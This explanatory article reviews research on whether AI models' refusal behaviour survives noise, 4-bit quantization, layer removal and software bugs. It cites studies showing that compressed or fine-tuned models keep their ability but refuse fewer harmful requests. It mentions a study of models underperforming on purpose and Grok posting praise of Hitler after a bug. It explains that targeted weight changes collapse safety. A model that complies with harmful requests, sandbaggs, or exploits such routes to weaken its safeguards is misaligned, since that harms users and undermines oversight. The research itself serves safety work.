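# How AI values and behaviour hold up under noise, damage and software faults

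## What does it mean for an AI system's values to survive a fault?

Developers try to give AI systems values, which here means stable tendencies that determine what a system aims at, permits and refuses. Researchers judge these values by behaviour, and the word implies nothing about inner experience. The values depend on ordinary computing machinery, which can go wrong. Memory chips corrupt numbers, programmers make mistakes, and engineers lose some of a model when they compress it to fit a phone. Whether the values still govern behaviour afterwards is a question for dependability engineering, which studies how computers fail, and for AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

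Some faults simply break a system, as when ChatGPT began answering users with nonsense on 20 February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an update had introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for words. On some configurations of graphics processors, the numbers came out slightly wrong, which produced the nonsense. The company's log shows that it identified the problem seven minutes after it started investigating, and that service was back to normal within eight hours.

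Other changes leave the system fluent. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested a compressed copy of a small Llama chat model. Its score for text quality was 8.49 points higher than the original's, but its rate of refusing harmful requests was 68 percentage points lower. A user who asked it for a summary or a recipe would have had no reason to suspect that it refused fewer harmful requests.

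### Where values reside

Chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks whose responses depend on billions of stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in stages. The network also computes temporary numbers, called activations, while it processes an input.

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the model learns from this to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They are unsure how complete this account is. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found experimental evidence that pre-training already shapes values. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and tested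 the effect of adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text, and reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. After identical further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. A fault in how a developer collects or filters text can therefore affect a model's values before the developer starts training for them.

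Alignment training comes next and is meant to make the model helpful, honest and unwilling to do harm. Developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters, and train the first network to produce answers that score highly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that what reward models favour differs systematically depending on the language model they were built from. Bugs at this stage can instil wrong values as well as weaken right ones. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the reward and trained a version of GPT-2 towards the text that raters had marked lowest.

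The results of training are stored in a model's weights, which failing memory can corrupt and compression can make less precise. The most common form of compression is quantization, which stores weights or activations with fewer bits to save memory and time. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the original's space. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command, whereas the safety evaluation covered the original model.

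Some of what governs an AI system's behaviour lies outside its weights. The system prompt, for example, is text that the operator places before every conversation, with instructions about role, tone and limits. Damage to the weights does not change this text, but a software update can delete or replace it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update in July 2025 fed obsolete instructions to xAI's chatbot, Grok, for 16 hours. Grok posted praise of Hitler, and xAI said that the underlying model was not the cause, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content*.

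A specification is an explicit statement of what a system should do, which may be a reward function, a goal, a formal property or a set of written rules. OpenAI's written rules are the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes their core as a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. No hardware fault can alter such a document, but it affects the model only through training or text in the prompt, and either route can fail. Some clauses of the Model Spec bind OpenAI rather than the model, such as a promise never to intentionally use system messages in its own products to compromise objectivity. That promise would not cover a bug with the same effect.

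The last place a fault can occur is the surrounding software, meaning the content filters, the permission checks, and the code that assembles the prompt and turns the model's numerical output into words. A mistake there can disable a filter or corrupt the output, as happened with some of Claude's replies in 2025, without changing the model's weights.

### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers use standard definitions of fault, error and failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. Suppose a defect in a memory chip flips one bit, so one of a chatbot's weights holds a wrong value, and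 the chatbot then gives a user instructions it would have refused to give the day before. The defect is the fault, the wrong value is the error, and giving the instructions is the failure.

Many errors never affect the system's behaviour. The wrong value may play no part in any later computation, or the system may have enough redundancy to correct for it. A fault can also lie dormant until a particular input activates it. This matters for refusal because most people never ask a chatbot for anything dangerous, so damage to its refusals could stay dormant through weeks of normal traffic.

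The vocabulary also covers two awkward cases. The first is compression, which engineers carry out on purpose. It fits what Avižienis and colleagues class as deliberate but non-malicious faults, which usually come from trade-offs and which people often recognise as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. The second is the specification fault, where a system does exactly what its specification requires and still fails because the specification did not capture what the system was for. Nobody has a complete specification of good conduct, so distinguishing correct service from failure will often require judgment when the fault affects values.

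AI researchers tend to use the term "perturbation" for any change to weights, activations, inputs or circumstances from the conditions under which developers established the behaviour, whether or not the change is a fault. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantization, noise in the weights or activations, and hardware faults among the changes that may degrade a model's safety behaviour without any attacker. It helps to sort such changes by place, duration and direction.

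A fault may be in the weights, the activations, the training code, the serving code that runs the finished model, or the environment. When the fault is in the environment, nothing inside the system has changed, and the trouble comes from a situation that training did not cover.

A corrupted weight stays in memory until somebody reloads the model, while a corrupted activation disappears when the computation ends. But even a brief fault can have lasting effects. A chatbot bases each new word on the ones before it, so one wrong word can change the rest of a reply. A training bug that lasts a single night affects every copy of the finished weights.

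The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. If we picture the weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, a perturbation is a step away from that point. A random perturbation is a step in a random direction, while a worst-case perturbation is a step of the same length in the most damaging direction, and their effects can differ enormously. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 3% of the weights, chosen for their role in safety, caused safety to collapse, while removing a similar share elsewhere left the model's capabilities intact. Many real faults fall between these extremes. The rounding error in a 4-bit copy isn't chosen to cause harm, but Kaya found that in two small models it shifted refusal in a consistent direction, while random errors of the same size averaged out to nearly nothing.

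### Four outcomes

A fault may produce no change in a system. It may cause graceful degradation, in which abilities and values weaken gradually and together. When this happens abruptly, the system collapses into gibberish and has too little competence left for the question of its values to arise. A fault may also cause selective loss, in which the system loses its values but keeps most of its ability, or inversion, in which it competently pursues the opposite of what its developers intended.

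The distinction between a broken system and a competent one with the wrong aim predates today's chatbots. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin. They had kept their skill but had lost the intended goal, or had never learned it. The cause was a changed environment rather than a fault, and the agents pursued a different goal rather than an opposite one, but the same test applies to all such cases. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes the test explicit: the system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, while its behaviour fits some other goal.

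Langosco and colleagues suggest that this kind of failure might be the more dangerous one, because an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable agent causes only accidents. That seems right about how bad things can get, but it is less convincing as a ranking of every case, since an accident in a system that runs a chemical plant could easily be worse than a chatbot's lapse. Selective loss also usually leads to harm only when someone exploits it, for example by making a harmful request to a model that has stopped refusing, whereas an inverted system can do harm without being asked.

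The stronger argument is that selective loss is harder to detect. Every user notices gibberish immediately. Selective loss is what engineers call an unsignalled failure. Ordinary answers look the same as before, and the people who discover that the model now helps with harmful requests are the least likely to report it. Developers' routine checks can miss it too. Kadadekar compared 45 compressed copies of six models with their originals. In nine copies, text quality had improved or stayed within two points of the original, while refusal had fallen by at least ten points. A team that tested safety only where text quality looked suspicious would plausibly have approved all nine.

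### How researchers measure survival

The usual measure of values is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person or, more often, another language model. For ability there are question sets with known answers, and there is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a reference text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $N$ pieces of text, given everything before it, then

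$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

None of these numbers means much alone. Take an invented model and two invented faults:

| | Before | After fault A | After fault B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate | 4% | 0% | 47% |
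| Ability test (guessing gives 25%) | 71% | 25% | 70% |
| Perplexity | 8.0 | 950 | 8.1 |

Fault A lowers the harmful-response rate only because the model now writes gibberish. Fault B barely changes the ability test score or perplexity, but the model now complies with nearly half of the harmful requests. Readers need all three rows to distinguish collapse from selective loss.

Real cases can be subtler than fault B. Kaya added half of the 4-bit rounding error to a Llama model of about three billion weights. Perplexity on the original model's own replies to harmless requests rose by about half a percent, which a routine check would probably miss. But compliance with jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round a refusal, fell by 5.8 points. It also fell with the full rounding error. This is not clearly an improvement, because the full 4-bit copy also refused harmless requests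 written in the same style 5.7 points more often than the original did. The evidence for that last figure is weaker, but it shows why a harmful-response rate needs to be paired with a test on harmless requests.

The measured rate of harm also depends on the judge. In one of Kaya's tests, which forced a Qwen model to begin each reply with the opening words of a compliant answer, the automatic judge marked 21% of replies as harmful, while human labels put the figure at 38%. Many replies had hit a length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended not to mark those as harmful. Verdicts on single prompts are also unstable. Even in 8-bit copies, whose predictions were almost identical to the originals', the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, with no clear change in the overall rate. So if a model answers one request it used to refuse, that is not yet evidence that it has lost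 its values.

A larger limit is that most experiments with faults test little besides whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is only one part of having values. A model could refuse every request for a weapon and still deceive its users, flatter them, or resist being switched off. Tice and colleagues tested models on 4,174 scenarios about deception, power-seeking and similar matters, and found that refusing harmful requests and behaving well in other ways don't always go together. Their best-behaved model chose the misaligned option slightly more often after standard safety training, which they attribute to that training's focus on misuse and toxic content. But their experiment studied training data and involved no faults, and multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for what a system would do.

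Even for refusal, research is limited. Kaya studied three models with three to four billion weights each, and Kadadekar's largest model had about seven billion. These models are all far smaller than the leading commercial systems. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes the findings on ordinary quantization as inconclusive and notes that much of the work tested models only in English.

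## Do trained values survive random noise?

Random noise is the easiest disturbance to study because it has no preferred direction and nobody has to design it. A researcher adds a small random amount to every weight or activation and repeats the usual tests. The amounts normally follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If refusal vanished under noise that left everything else working, almost any fault could remove a model's values. Even if refusal survived, faults with a pattern, such as rounding errors, could do harm.

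*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) described a "safety basin", a region around an aligned model's weights within which a randomly perturbed copy stays about as safe as the original. Outside that region, the copy becomes less safe. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to other abilities and studied its limits in detail. In other experiments, with noise in the activations or with harder requests, refusal declined more steadily.

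### How wide the basins are

Chen and colleagues start from a model's weights θ and draw a direction δ, which consists of one random number for each weight. They move the model along that direction by a step α, so that its weights become θ + αδ, and test the result. Many values of α give a curve:

$$L(\alpha) = T\big(S(\theta + \alpha\delta)\big)$$

Here S is the share of test items that the model answers correctly or, on the safety test, safely. T rescales S so that 0 is the best score and 1 is the worst. If noise did not affect a model, its T would stay at 0. The tests cover general knowledge, school mathematics, programming, and safety on AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests.

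In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion weights, small steps have little effect, but larger ones cause a sharp decline. Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score up to a step of 0.001, and its scores in mathematics (84%) and general knowledge (76%) did not change up to 0.0015. Its programming score fell sooner, from 88% to 80% at a step of 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

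The researchers checked whether the floor is flat only because the noise is too weak to change what the model writes. They asked noisy copies of the same model for a plan to hack into a government database, with all other randomness switched off. The copies worded their replies differently, and one offered advice on cybersecurity instead, but all refused.

The basins grow with model size. Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models and found hardly any basin in the smallest, which has half a billion weights. The largest, with 32 billion, had a basin nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion model. In a small model they trained themselves, the basin also widened during pre-training.

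The width of the safety basin differs between model families. In the Llama and Qwen models, it was about as wide as the basin for general knowledge, so noise strong enough to remove refusal would also remove much of the model's competence. The Mistral model's safety basin was much narrower than its general one, so some noise levels caused a selective loss in which the model refused less but kept its general knowledge. Three models that handle images as well as text also had a narrower basin for safety than for reading text in pictures. Chen and colleagues say that the width depends on the model and its training settings, but they did not isolate which settings matter.

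A curve along one line tells us little about a space with billions of dimensions, so the researchers sampled many random steps, counted how often the score stayed exactly the same, and calculated a lower limit on the true share of directions that leave it unchanged. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, they report 99% confidence that this share is over 90% at a noise scale of 0.01 and over 65% at 0.02. These scales are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes the test as using steps only up to 0.003 and reports that the model's programming score had already reached zero at 0.006. The claim that most directions are harmless seems well supported, but how far one can go along them is less certain. The safer figure to rely on is 0.003, which most of the paper's later calculations use.

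### The worst direction and the directions of training

Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction by repeatedly adjusting δ to make the model fail, while keeping δ the same length as the random noise. Every ability they tested, in every model, collapsed at the smallest step on their graph.

A model can be robust to weight changes in nearly all directions but vulnerable to changes in a few, because random noise in high dimensions usually moves the weights very little along any one direction. Gaussian noise of scale σ in d weights typically has a total length of about σ√d, or 84,000σ for seven billion weights. This length is spread over all the dimensions, so the part along any one chosen direction is usually only about σ. Suppose a model stops refusing once its weights have moved 10σ along one particular direction. Random noise moves the weights thousands of times further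 than that in total, but almost never 10σ in that direction. A deliberate step of 10σ in that direction would remove refusal at once. Sampling a million more random steps would not reveal the danger either, so passing such a test shows that harmful directions are rare but doesn't show how harmful they are.

Further training, known as fine-tuning, also moves a model's weights in a particular direction, and developers routinely fine-tune models that others have released. Chen and colleagues moved the original weights of Qwen2.5-7B in the directions of three fine-tuned versions, scaling the changes to match the random noise. Safety held up as well in the direction of a later official version as in a random direction. The safety basin was narrower and had steeper sides in the direction of a version trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Refusal collapsed quickly in the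 direction of the third version, which had received ten steps of training on harmful AdvBench examples, while mathematics, programming and general knowledge survived. The safety basin was also much narrower in a direction computed from code with hidden security flaws than in one computed from sound code, although the basins for general knowledge were equally wide.

The distances show that the size of a weight change matters little without its direction. At a noise scale of 0.003, the basin of Qwen2.5-7B has a radius of about 251. The official version lay 152 from the original weights, the Alpaca versions 3.14 or less, and a version trained on AdvBench 0.071, about a 3,500th of the radius. Chen and colleagues think benign fine-tuning preserves a model's abilities, and cite as support that all these distances fall inside the basin. But harmful fine-tuning also falls inside it, so being within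 the radius cannot be what protects a model.

They also suggest that the damage from random noise is an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, since training meant to improve a model should hurt it less than noise would. This limit only helps someone who already knows that the training is benign for safety. In an earlier experiment they cite, one pass of training on Alpaca, a dataset not designed to weaken safety, raised the harmful-response rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%.

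### What the mathematics guarantees

There is a way to obtain a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. Suppose that an operator adds fresh Gaussian noise of scale σ to the weights each time the model answers, and that the average score of this noisy system on some test is p, where 1 is perfect. If something then shifts the weights by δ, a change of length ‖δ‖, Chen and colleagues show that the new average score is at least

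$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. The result comes from randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers developed to protect image classifiers against doctored inputs.

In the formula's worst case, a flat boundary separates all the bad settings of the weights from the good ones. If 99% of the noisy copies land on the good side, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the original weights, because a Gaussian number is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean about 1% of the time. Shifting the weights by σ straight towards the boundary leaves them 1.33σ away, and about 91% of copies still land on the good side. A shift of 3σ puts the weights past the boundary, and only 25% of copies land on the good side. With any other arrangement, or a shift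 of the same size in any other direction, at least as many copies are good.

The guarantee applies to the noisy system's average and does not cover any single fixed set of weights, which is what developers normally deploy. It also becomes negligible within a few σ, whereas a typical random step is 84,000σ long. Its range is so much shorter because it has to allow for the worst direction, which a random step almost never takes. For Qwen2.5-7B, with σ at 0.003 and an average safety score of 0.9, the guaranteed score is 0.61 after a shift of 0.003 and only 0.02 after a shift of 0.01. All the fine-tuned versions that Chen and colleagues measured were more than 0.01 from the original model, and the one trained on harmful requests was about 24σ away. A larger σ would extend the guarantee, but noisier copies also perform worse, which lowers the average safety score.

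### Noise in the activations

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to a model's activations rather than its weights. They added it at every layer, with a fresh sample at each step of the computation. They were motivated partly by *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024), which found that noise in the weights can improve the performance of models made to underperform. If noise disrupts that kind of behaviour, added late to a model, it might disrupt refusal as well.

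The experiment used open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Yi families. Each responded to harmful requests in 12 trials at every noise level, and an automatic judge, Llama Guard 2, marked the answers as safe or unsafe. The first version of the paper reports that harmful output rose by up to 27%, and the latest version, which used several judges, reports up to 30%. The detailed results show that these are percentage points. The rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 32% for Llama-3-8B, from 1% to 31% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% for the Gemma model with 2 billion weights. It rose less for the Gemma-2 model with 27 billion weights, from 2% to 16%. Yi-1.5 gave harmful answers to 30% of requests before noise was added, and this rose to 35%.

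Shahani and Scheutz chose each model's noise range separately, looking for levels that noticeably changed the score while the text stayed readable. The results therefore show that most of these models have a range in which they write coherently and refuse less, but not how likely an actual fault is to put a model in that range. The experiment also didn't measure the models' abilities at the same noise levels, so readable text is the only evidence that the models stayed competent.

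As the noise increased, Qwen2.5-7B went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or none at all, so no level of noise removed only its refusals. Shahani and Scheutz suspect that this is because its developers used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that rewarded harmlessness. That explanation is plausible but untested. Qwen2, which did lose refusals, also had a different architecture and less pre-training data (7 trillion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for Qwen2.5).

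DeepSeek trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on the written reasoning of its R1 model. With no noise added, this version gave harmful answers to 71% of the requests, compared with 1% for the ordinary chat version. This 70-point difference is one of the largest losses of refusal in the study, and more than twice the largest rise in harmful answers that noise produced.

Shahani and Scheutz tested whether more thorough training protects a behaviour by training copies of the small Gemma model on mathematics problems, varying the number of distinct examples and the number of passes over them. The better-trained copies did better at first, but all the copies performed similarly under heavy noise. Shahani and Scheutz expect the same of safety training, though this experiment tested only mathematics.

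They also examined reasoning, using the DeepSeek version of Llama and 15 competition problems. Without noise, the model solved four, made an arithmetic error in one and failed to finish ten. At a noise scale of 0.005, it solved 4.2 on average over five runs but made 2.4 arithmetic errors, although its solutions still set up the right equations and followed a logical order. At 0.009, it solved only 1.4 and left 12.6 unfinished, so the description "largely intact" in the paper's first version holds only at the lower noise levels. The noisy model also seemed to check itself more often. But when the researchers planted mistakes in its notes, it corrected about 83% of them with or without mild noise, which suggests that it checked itself more because it had more errors to notice.

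Shahani and Scheutz infer that developers might make safety more robust by having models reason about harm before answering. The mathematics results cannot establish this, because orderly reasoning can lead to compliance as easily as to refusal. The model that kept its reasoning in order complied with 71% of harmful requests.

### Steady erosion in a Llama model

*Aligned but Fragile* brings noise in weights, noise in activations and quantization together in one experiment. It defines the robustness gap of a model with weights θ as

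$$\mathrm{Rob}_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[f(\theta + \rho v)\big] - f(\theta).$$

The function f is the loss on safety training data, which is high when the model is unlikely to give the safe answers. The vector v is Gaussian noise, ρ sets its size, and 𝔼 means the average over many draws. The gap is how much the noise raises the safety loss on average. Two models can have the same loss on the original weights but very different gaps.

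The main experiment tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table shows two automatic judges' scores for the model's replies, its perplexity, and its average accuracy on 11 ability tests. Activation noise levels are relative to the normal spread of the activations.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Ability | Harmful, LlamaGuard3 | Harmful, HarmBench judge |
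|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 0.678 | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 0.653 | 18.3% | 21.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 0.560 | 37.0% | 25.7% |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 0.649 | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 0.599 | 22.3% | 16.7% |
| Activation noise, 0.05 | 9.6 | 0.650 | 12.0% | 14.2% |
| Activation noise, 0.08 | 12.3 | 0.606 | 19.3% | 20.3% |
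| Activation noise, 0.10 | 15.9 | 0.569 | 37.3% | 25.7% |
| Activation noise, 0.12 | 22.3 | 0.518 | 62.7% | 23.3% |

Even mild noise raised the harmful-response rate a little, and stronger noise raised it further, as measured by LlamaGuard3. Ability fell too. A Qwen model that the same researchers reduced to gibberish still scored 0.313 on the ability tests, mostly by luck. Under the strongest activation noise, the Llama model lost over two-fifths of its score above that baseline, which looks more like general degradation than selective loss of trained values. The 4-bit copy is a clearer case of selective loss, since its harmful-response rate more than doubled while its ability score fell by 0.025.

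The 62.7% figure needs particular caution because the two judges gave conflicting results. LlamaGuard3 put the rate far above the 37.3% at the previous noise level, while the HarmBench judge recorded a slight fall, from 25.7% to 23.3%. Some of the rise at high noise probably comes from LlamaGuard3 misclassifying broken text as harmful. It marked 72% of replies as harmful from the gibberish-writing Qwen model, a copy of Qwen2-7B with 4-bit weights and activations and a perplexity of 3,232. The HarmBench judge marked none. A third method, which looks for the usual opening phrases of a refusal, scored the model as 100% harmful because gibberish contains no such phrases. Shahani and Scheutz acknowledge the same weakness in Llama Guard 2, and say they kept the noise low enough for coherent text and checked replies by hand.

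### Training for a smaller gap

The remedy in *Aligned but Fragile* has two stages. The first is 100 steps of ordinary safety training, which uses the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. The second is ten steps of zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the direction by trial. It adds a small random change βv to the weights, subtracts the same change from the original weights, and compares the losses:

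$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

The weights then move a little way against g. Each estimate uses the loss at perturbed points, so the method in effect lowers the average loss over a neighbourhood rather than the loss at a single point. The researchers prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, one such step reduces the expected robustness gap of a model that ordinary training can no longer improve. They apply the steps only to the layers whose disturbance raises the safety loss most. These are the harmful-response rates by LlamaGuard3's count:

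| Condition | Original | After ordinary training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 18.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 37.0% | 25.0% | 17.7% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 22.3% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 37.3% | 26.0% | 23.7% |

Refinement adds only about two and a half minutes to 19 minutes of training, but its gains are small, except for the drop from 25.0% to 17.7%. The reported rates are consistent with a set of 300 requests, on which one percentage point is three answers. In a version of the experiment that refined all the layers, the harmful-response rates under level-2 weight noise did not change.

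Ordinary training accounted for most of the improvement, including the improvement in robustness. Before it, 4-bit weights added ten points to the harmful-response rate, and afterwards they added fewer than three. The increase from level-2 weight noise fell from 14 points to five. These results are in tension with Shahani and Scheutz's expectation, based on mathematics, that more safety training gives no extra protection. The extra training also worsened the undisturbed model's perplexity, from 8.3 to 9.4.

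Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin earlier, by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a 127-million-parameter model throughout pre-training. When they later fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, its perplexity on ordinary web text rose from about 19 to 29, compared with a rise from about 19 to 33 for an otherwise identical model pre-trained without the noise. They did not test whether the method also protects refusal.

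### Why some results are flat and others are not

Studies disagree about whether performance holds steady under small amounts of noise or declines gradually, partly because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and found that its accuracy stayed flat over a range of noise levels, while the probability it gave to the right answers fell smoothly. They say this explains why Peng and colleagues had found a gradual decline. Noise may also make refusals less probable before any reply changes, so a flat harmful-response rate can hide a weakening tendency to refuse.

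The choice of requests probably matters too. AdvBench requests are plainly harmful, and Qwen2.5-7B had a perfect safety score on them before noise was added. Llama-3-8B failed 8% to 11% of the time on HarmBench before any noise, so more of its refusals were presumably borderline. Chen and colleagues found that basins are wider for easy ability tests than for hard ones. Neither study compared easy and hard harmful requests on the same noisy model, which would show whether this holds for refusal.

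Noise scale may account for some of the rest. *Aligned but Fragile* gives its weight-noise levels as 1, 1.5 and 2, without a unit. Taken literally, these are far larger than the weights themselves, which are mostly a few hundredths in size, so the unit may be a thousandth. If so, the experiment tests noise just above the range in which Chen and colleagues report a perfect safety score. Their looser definition of a basin also allows some loss of safety. At a scale of 0.003, it guarantees an average safety score of only 0.9, so the model could give harmful answers to a tenth of the requests that the original refused. The 14-point rise that LlamaGuard3 recorded under level-2 weight noise is fairly close to that.

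The model family makes a difference. Shahani and Scheutz used the same method on all their models and found rises of five to thirty points, except in Qwen2.5, which showed none. They did not test why. Size alone does not explain the difference. Basins grew steadily with size within the Qwen2.5 family, but Shahani and Scheutz found no consistent link between size and resilience, and their 7-billion-weight Gemma was less resilient than the 2-billion-weight one. All of these are small open models, the largest with 32 billion weights, so neither pattern can safely be extended to the leading commercial systems.

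In the Llama model, refusal fell roughly in step with ability, whether the noise was added to weights or activations. Level-1 weight noise and activation noise of 0.05 both left ability at about 0.65, with harmful-response rates of 11% and 12%. Level-2 weight noise and activation noise of 0.08 both left it at about 0.60, with rates of 22% and 19%. Comparing cases by perplexity instead makes activations look more fragile than weights. Level-2 weight noise and the strongest activation noise raised perplexity to similar values, 20.8 and 22.3, but LlamaGuard3 flagged 22.3% of responses as harmful in the first case and 62.7% in the second.

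Four-bit weights are an exception to that pattern. Rounding the weights to four bits also reduced ability to about 0.65, but the harmful-response rate was 18% as measured by LlamaGuard3 and 21% as measured by the HarmBench judge, compared with 11% to 15% for noise that reduced ability as much. Rounding therefore seems to have damaged refusal more than random noise did, as one would expect if rounding errors push the weights in a direction that matters for safety. However, the same rounding did not raise the harmful-response rate of Qwen2-7B, which went from 31% to 28%.

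## What happens to values when parts of a model are removed or compressed?

Noise changes every weight a little, whereas damage and compression can remove parts of a model entirely. In the 1980s, psychologists such as David Rumelhart and James McClelland modelled the mind with networks of simple connected units, an approach known as connectionism, and argued that these networks degrade gracefully when units are lost. Each piece of knowledge is spread across many units, so losing a few makes the network slightly worse at many things but doesn't erase any single piece of knowledge. If the same holds for language models, small losses should cause small changes, no single part should be indispensable, and values and abilities should weaken together.

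How well a function survives random losses depends on how the network stores it. Suppose that refusal needs all of 50 particular units, and that each unit has an independent chance p of failing. Refusal then survives with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 0.61 if 1% of units fail and 0.08 if 5% do. If every unit in the network contributed equally to refusal, the same failures would cost it only 1% or 5% of its signal. The table adds two other arrangements:

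| What refusal depends on | 1% of units fail | 5% of units fail |
|---|---|---|
| One particular unit | survives with probability 0.99 | 0.95 |
| All of 50 particular units | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Either of two separate sets of 50 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Every unit equally | loses 1% of its signal | loses 5% of its signal |

A backup set helps a good deal when damage is light but very little when it is heavy. A function that depends on a single unit nearly always survives random damage, but it is lost if that unit fails. Real language models have plenty of redundancy, but many also have a few essential parts.

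### Deleting whole layers

A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, each of which reads a running total, called the residual stream, and adds to it. If a layer is deleted, the later layers still receive everything the remaining earlier layers have added.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They tested the altered models on a million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text. Without retraining, the models generally kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping layers did less harm than deleting them, and models with more layers held up better.

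The first layer was an exception, because deleting it made the models' predictions of the next token almost completely uncertain. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in the Pythia models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had similarly reported that deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity.

Lad and colleagues suspect that the running total to which each layer adds its output lets a model learn many short paths from input to output. These paths jointly predict the next token, so losing one rarely changes the result. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, possibly because its training included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, or because each of its layers holds fewer weights.

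These experiments support the idea that most of the network degrades gracefully, but they measure only how well the model predicts ordinary text. Refusal often depends on the first few words of a reply to an unusual request, so a model could stop refusing without any visible change in its average prediction score over a million ordinary tokens.

### How the rest of a model compensates

Some of this robustness comes from self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a part that researchers have removed. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes the information at each word. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

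Because the layers' contributions add up, researchers can calculate how much one head adds directly to the logit of the correct token. This is the head's direct effect (DE). They then replace the head's output with its output on some unrelated text, and run the rest of the model as usual. If nothing else reacted, the logit would fall by the whole of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between what happens and what would have happened without any reaction:

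$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head's direct effect on the logit is 0.5, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has compensated for three-fifths of the head's direct effect.

Some of the compensation comes from other attention heads that do more of the same work. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a model with seven billion weights 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed an attention layer that supported the answer, a later attention layer often contributed more.

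Removing a component can also have a smaller effect because some late components normally push the leading answer's logit down, and they push less when that answer has less support. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

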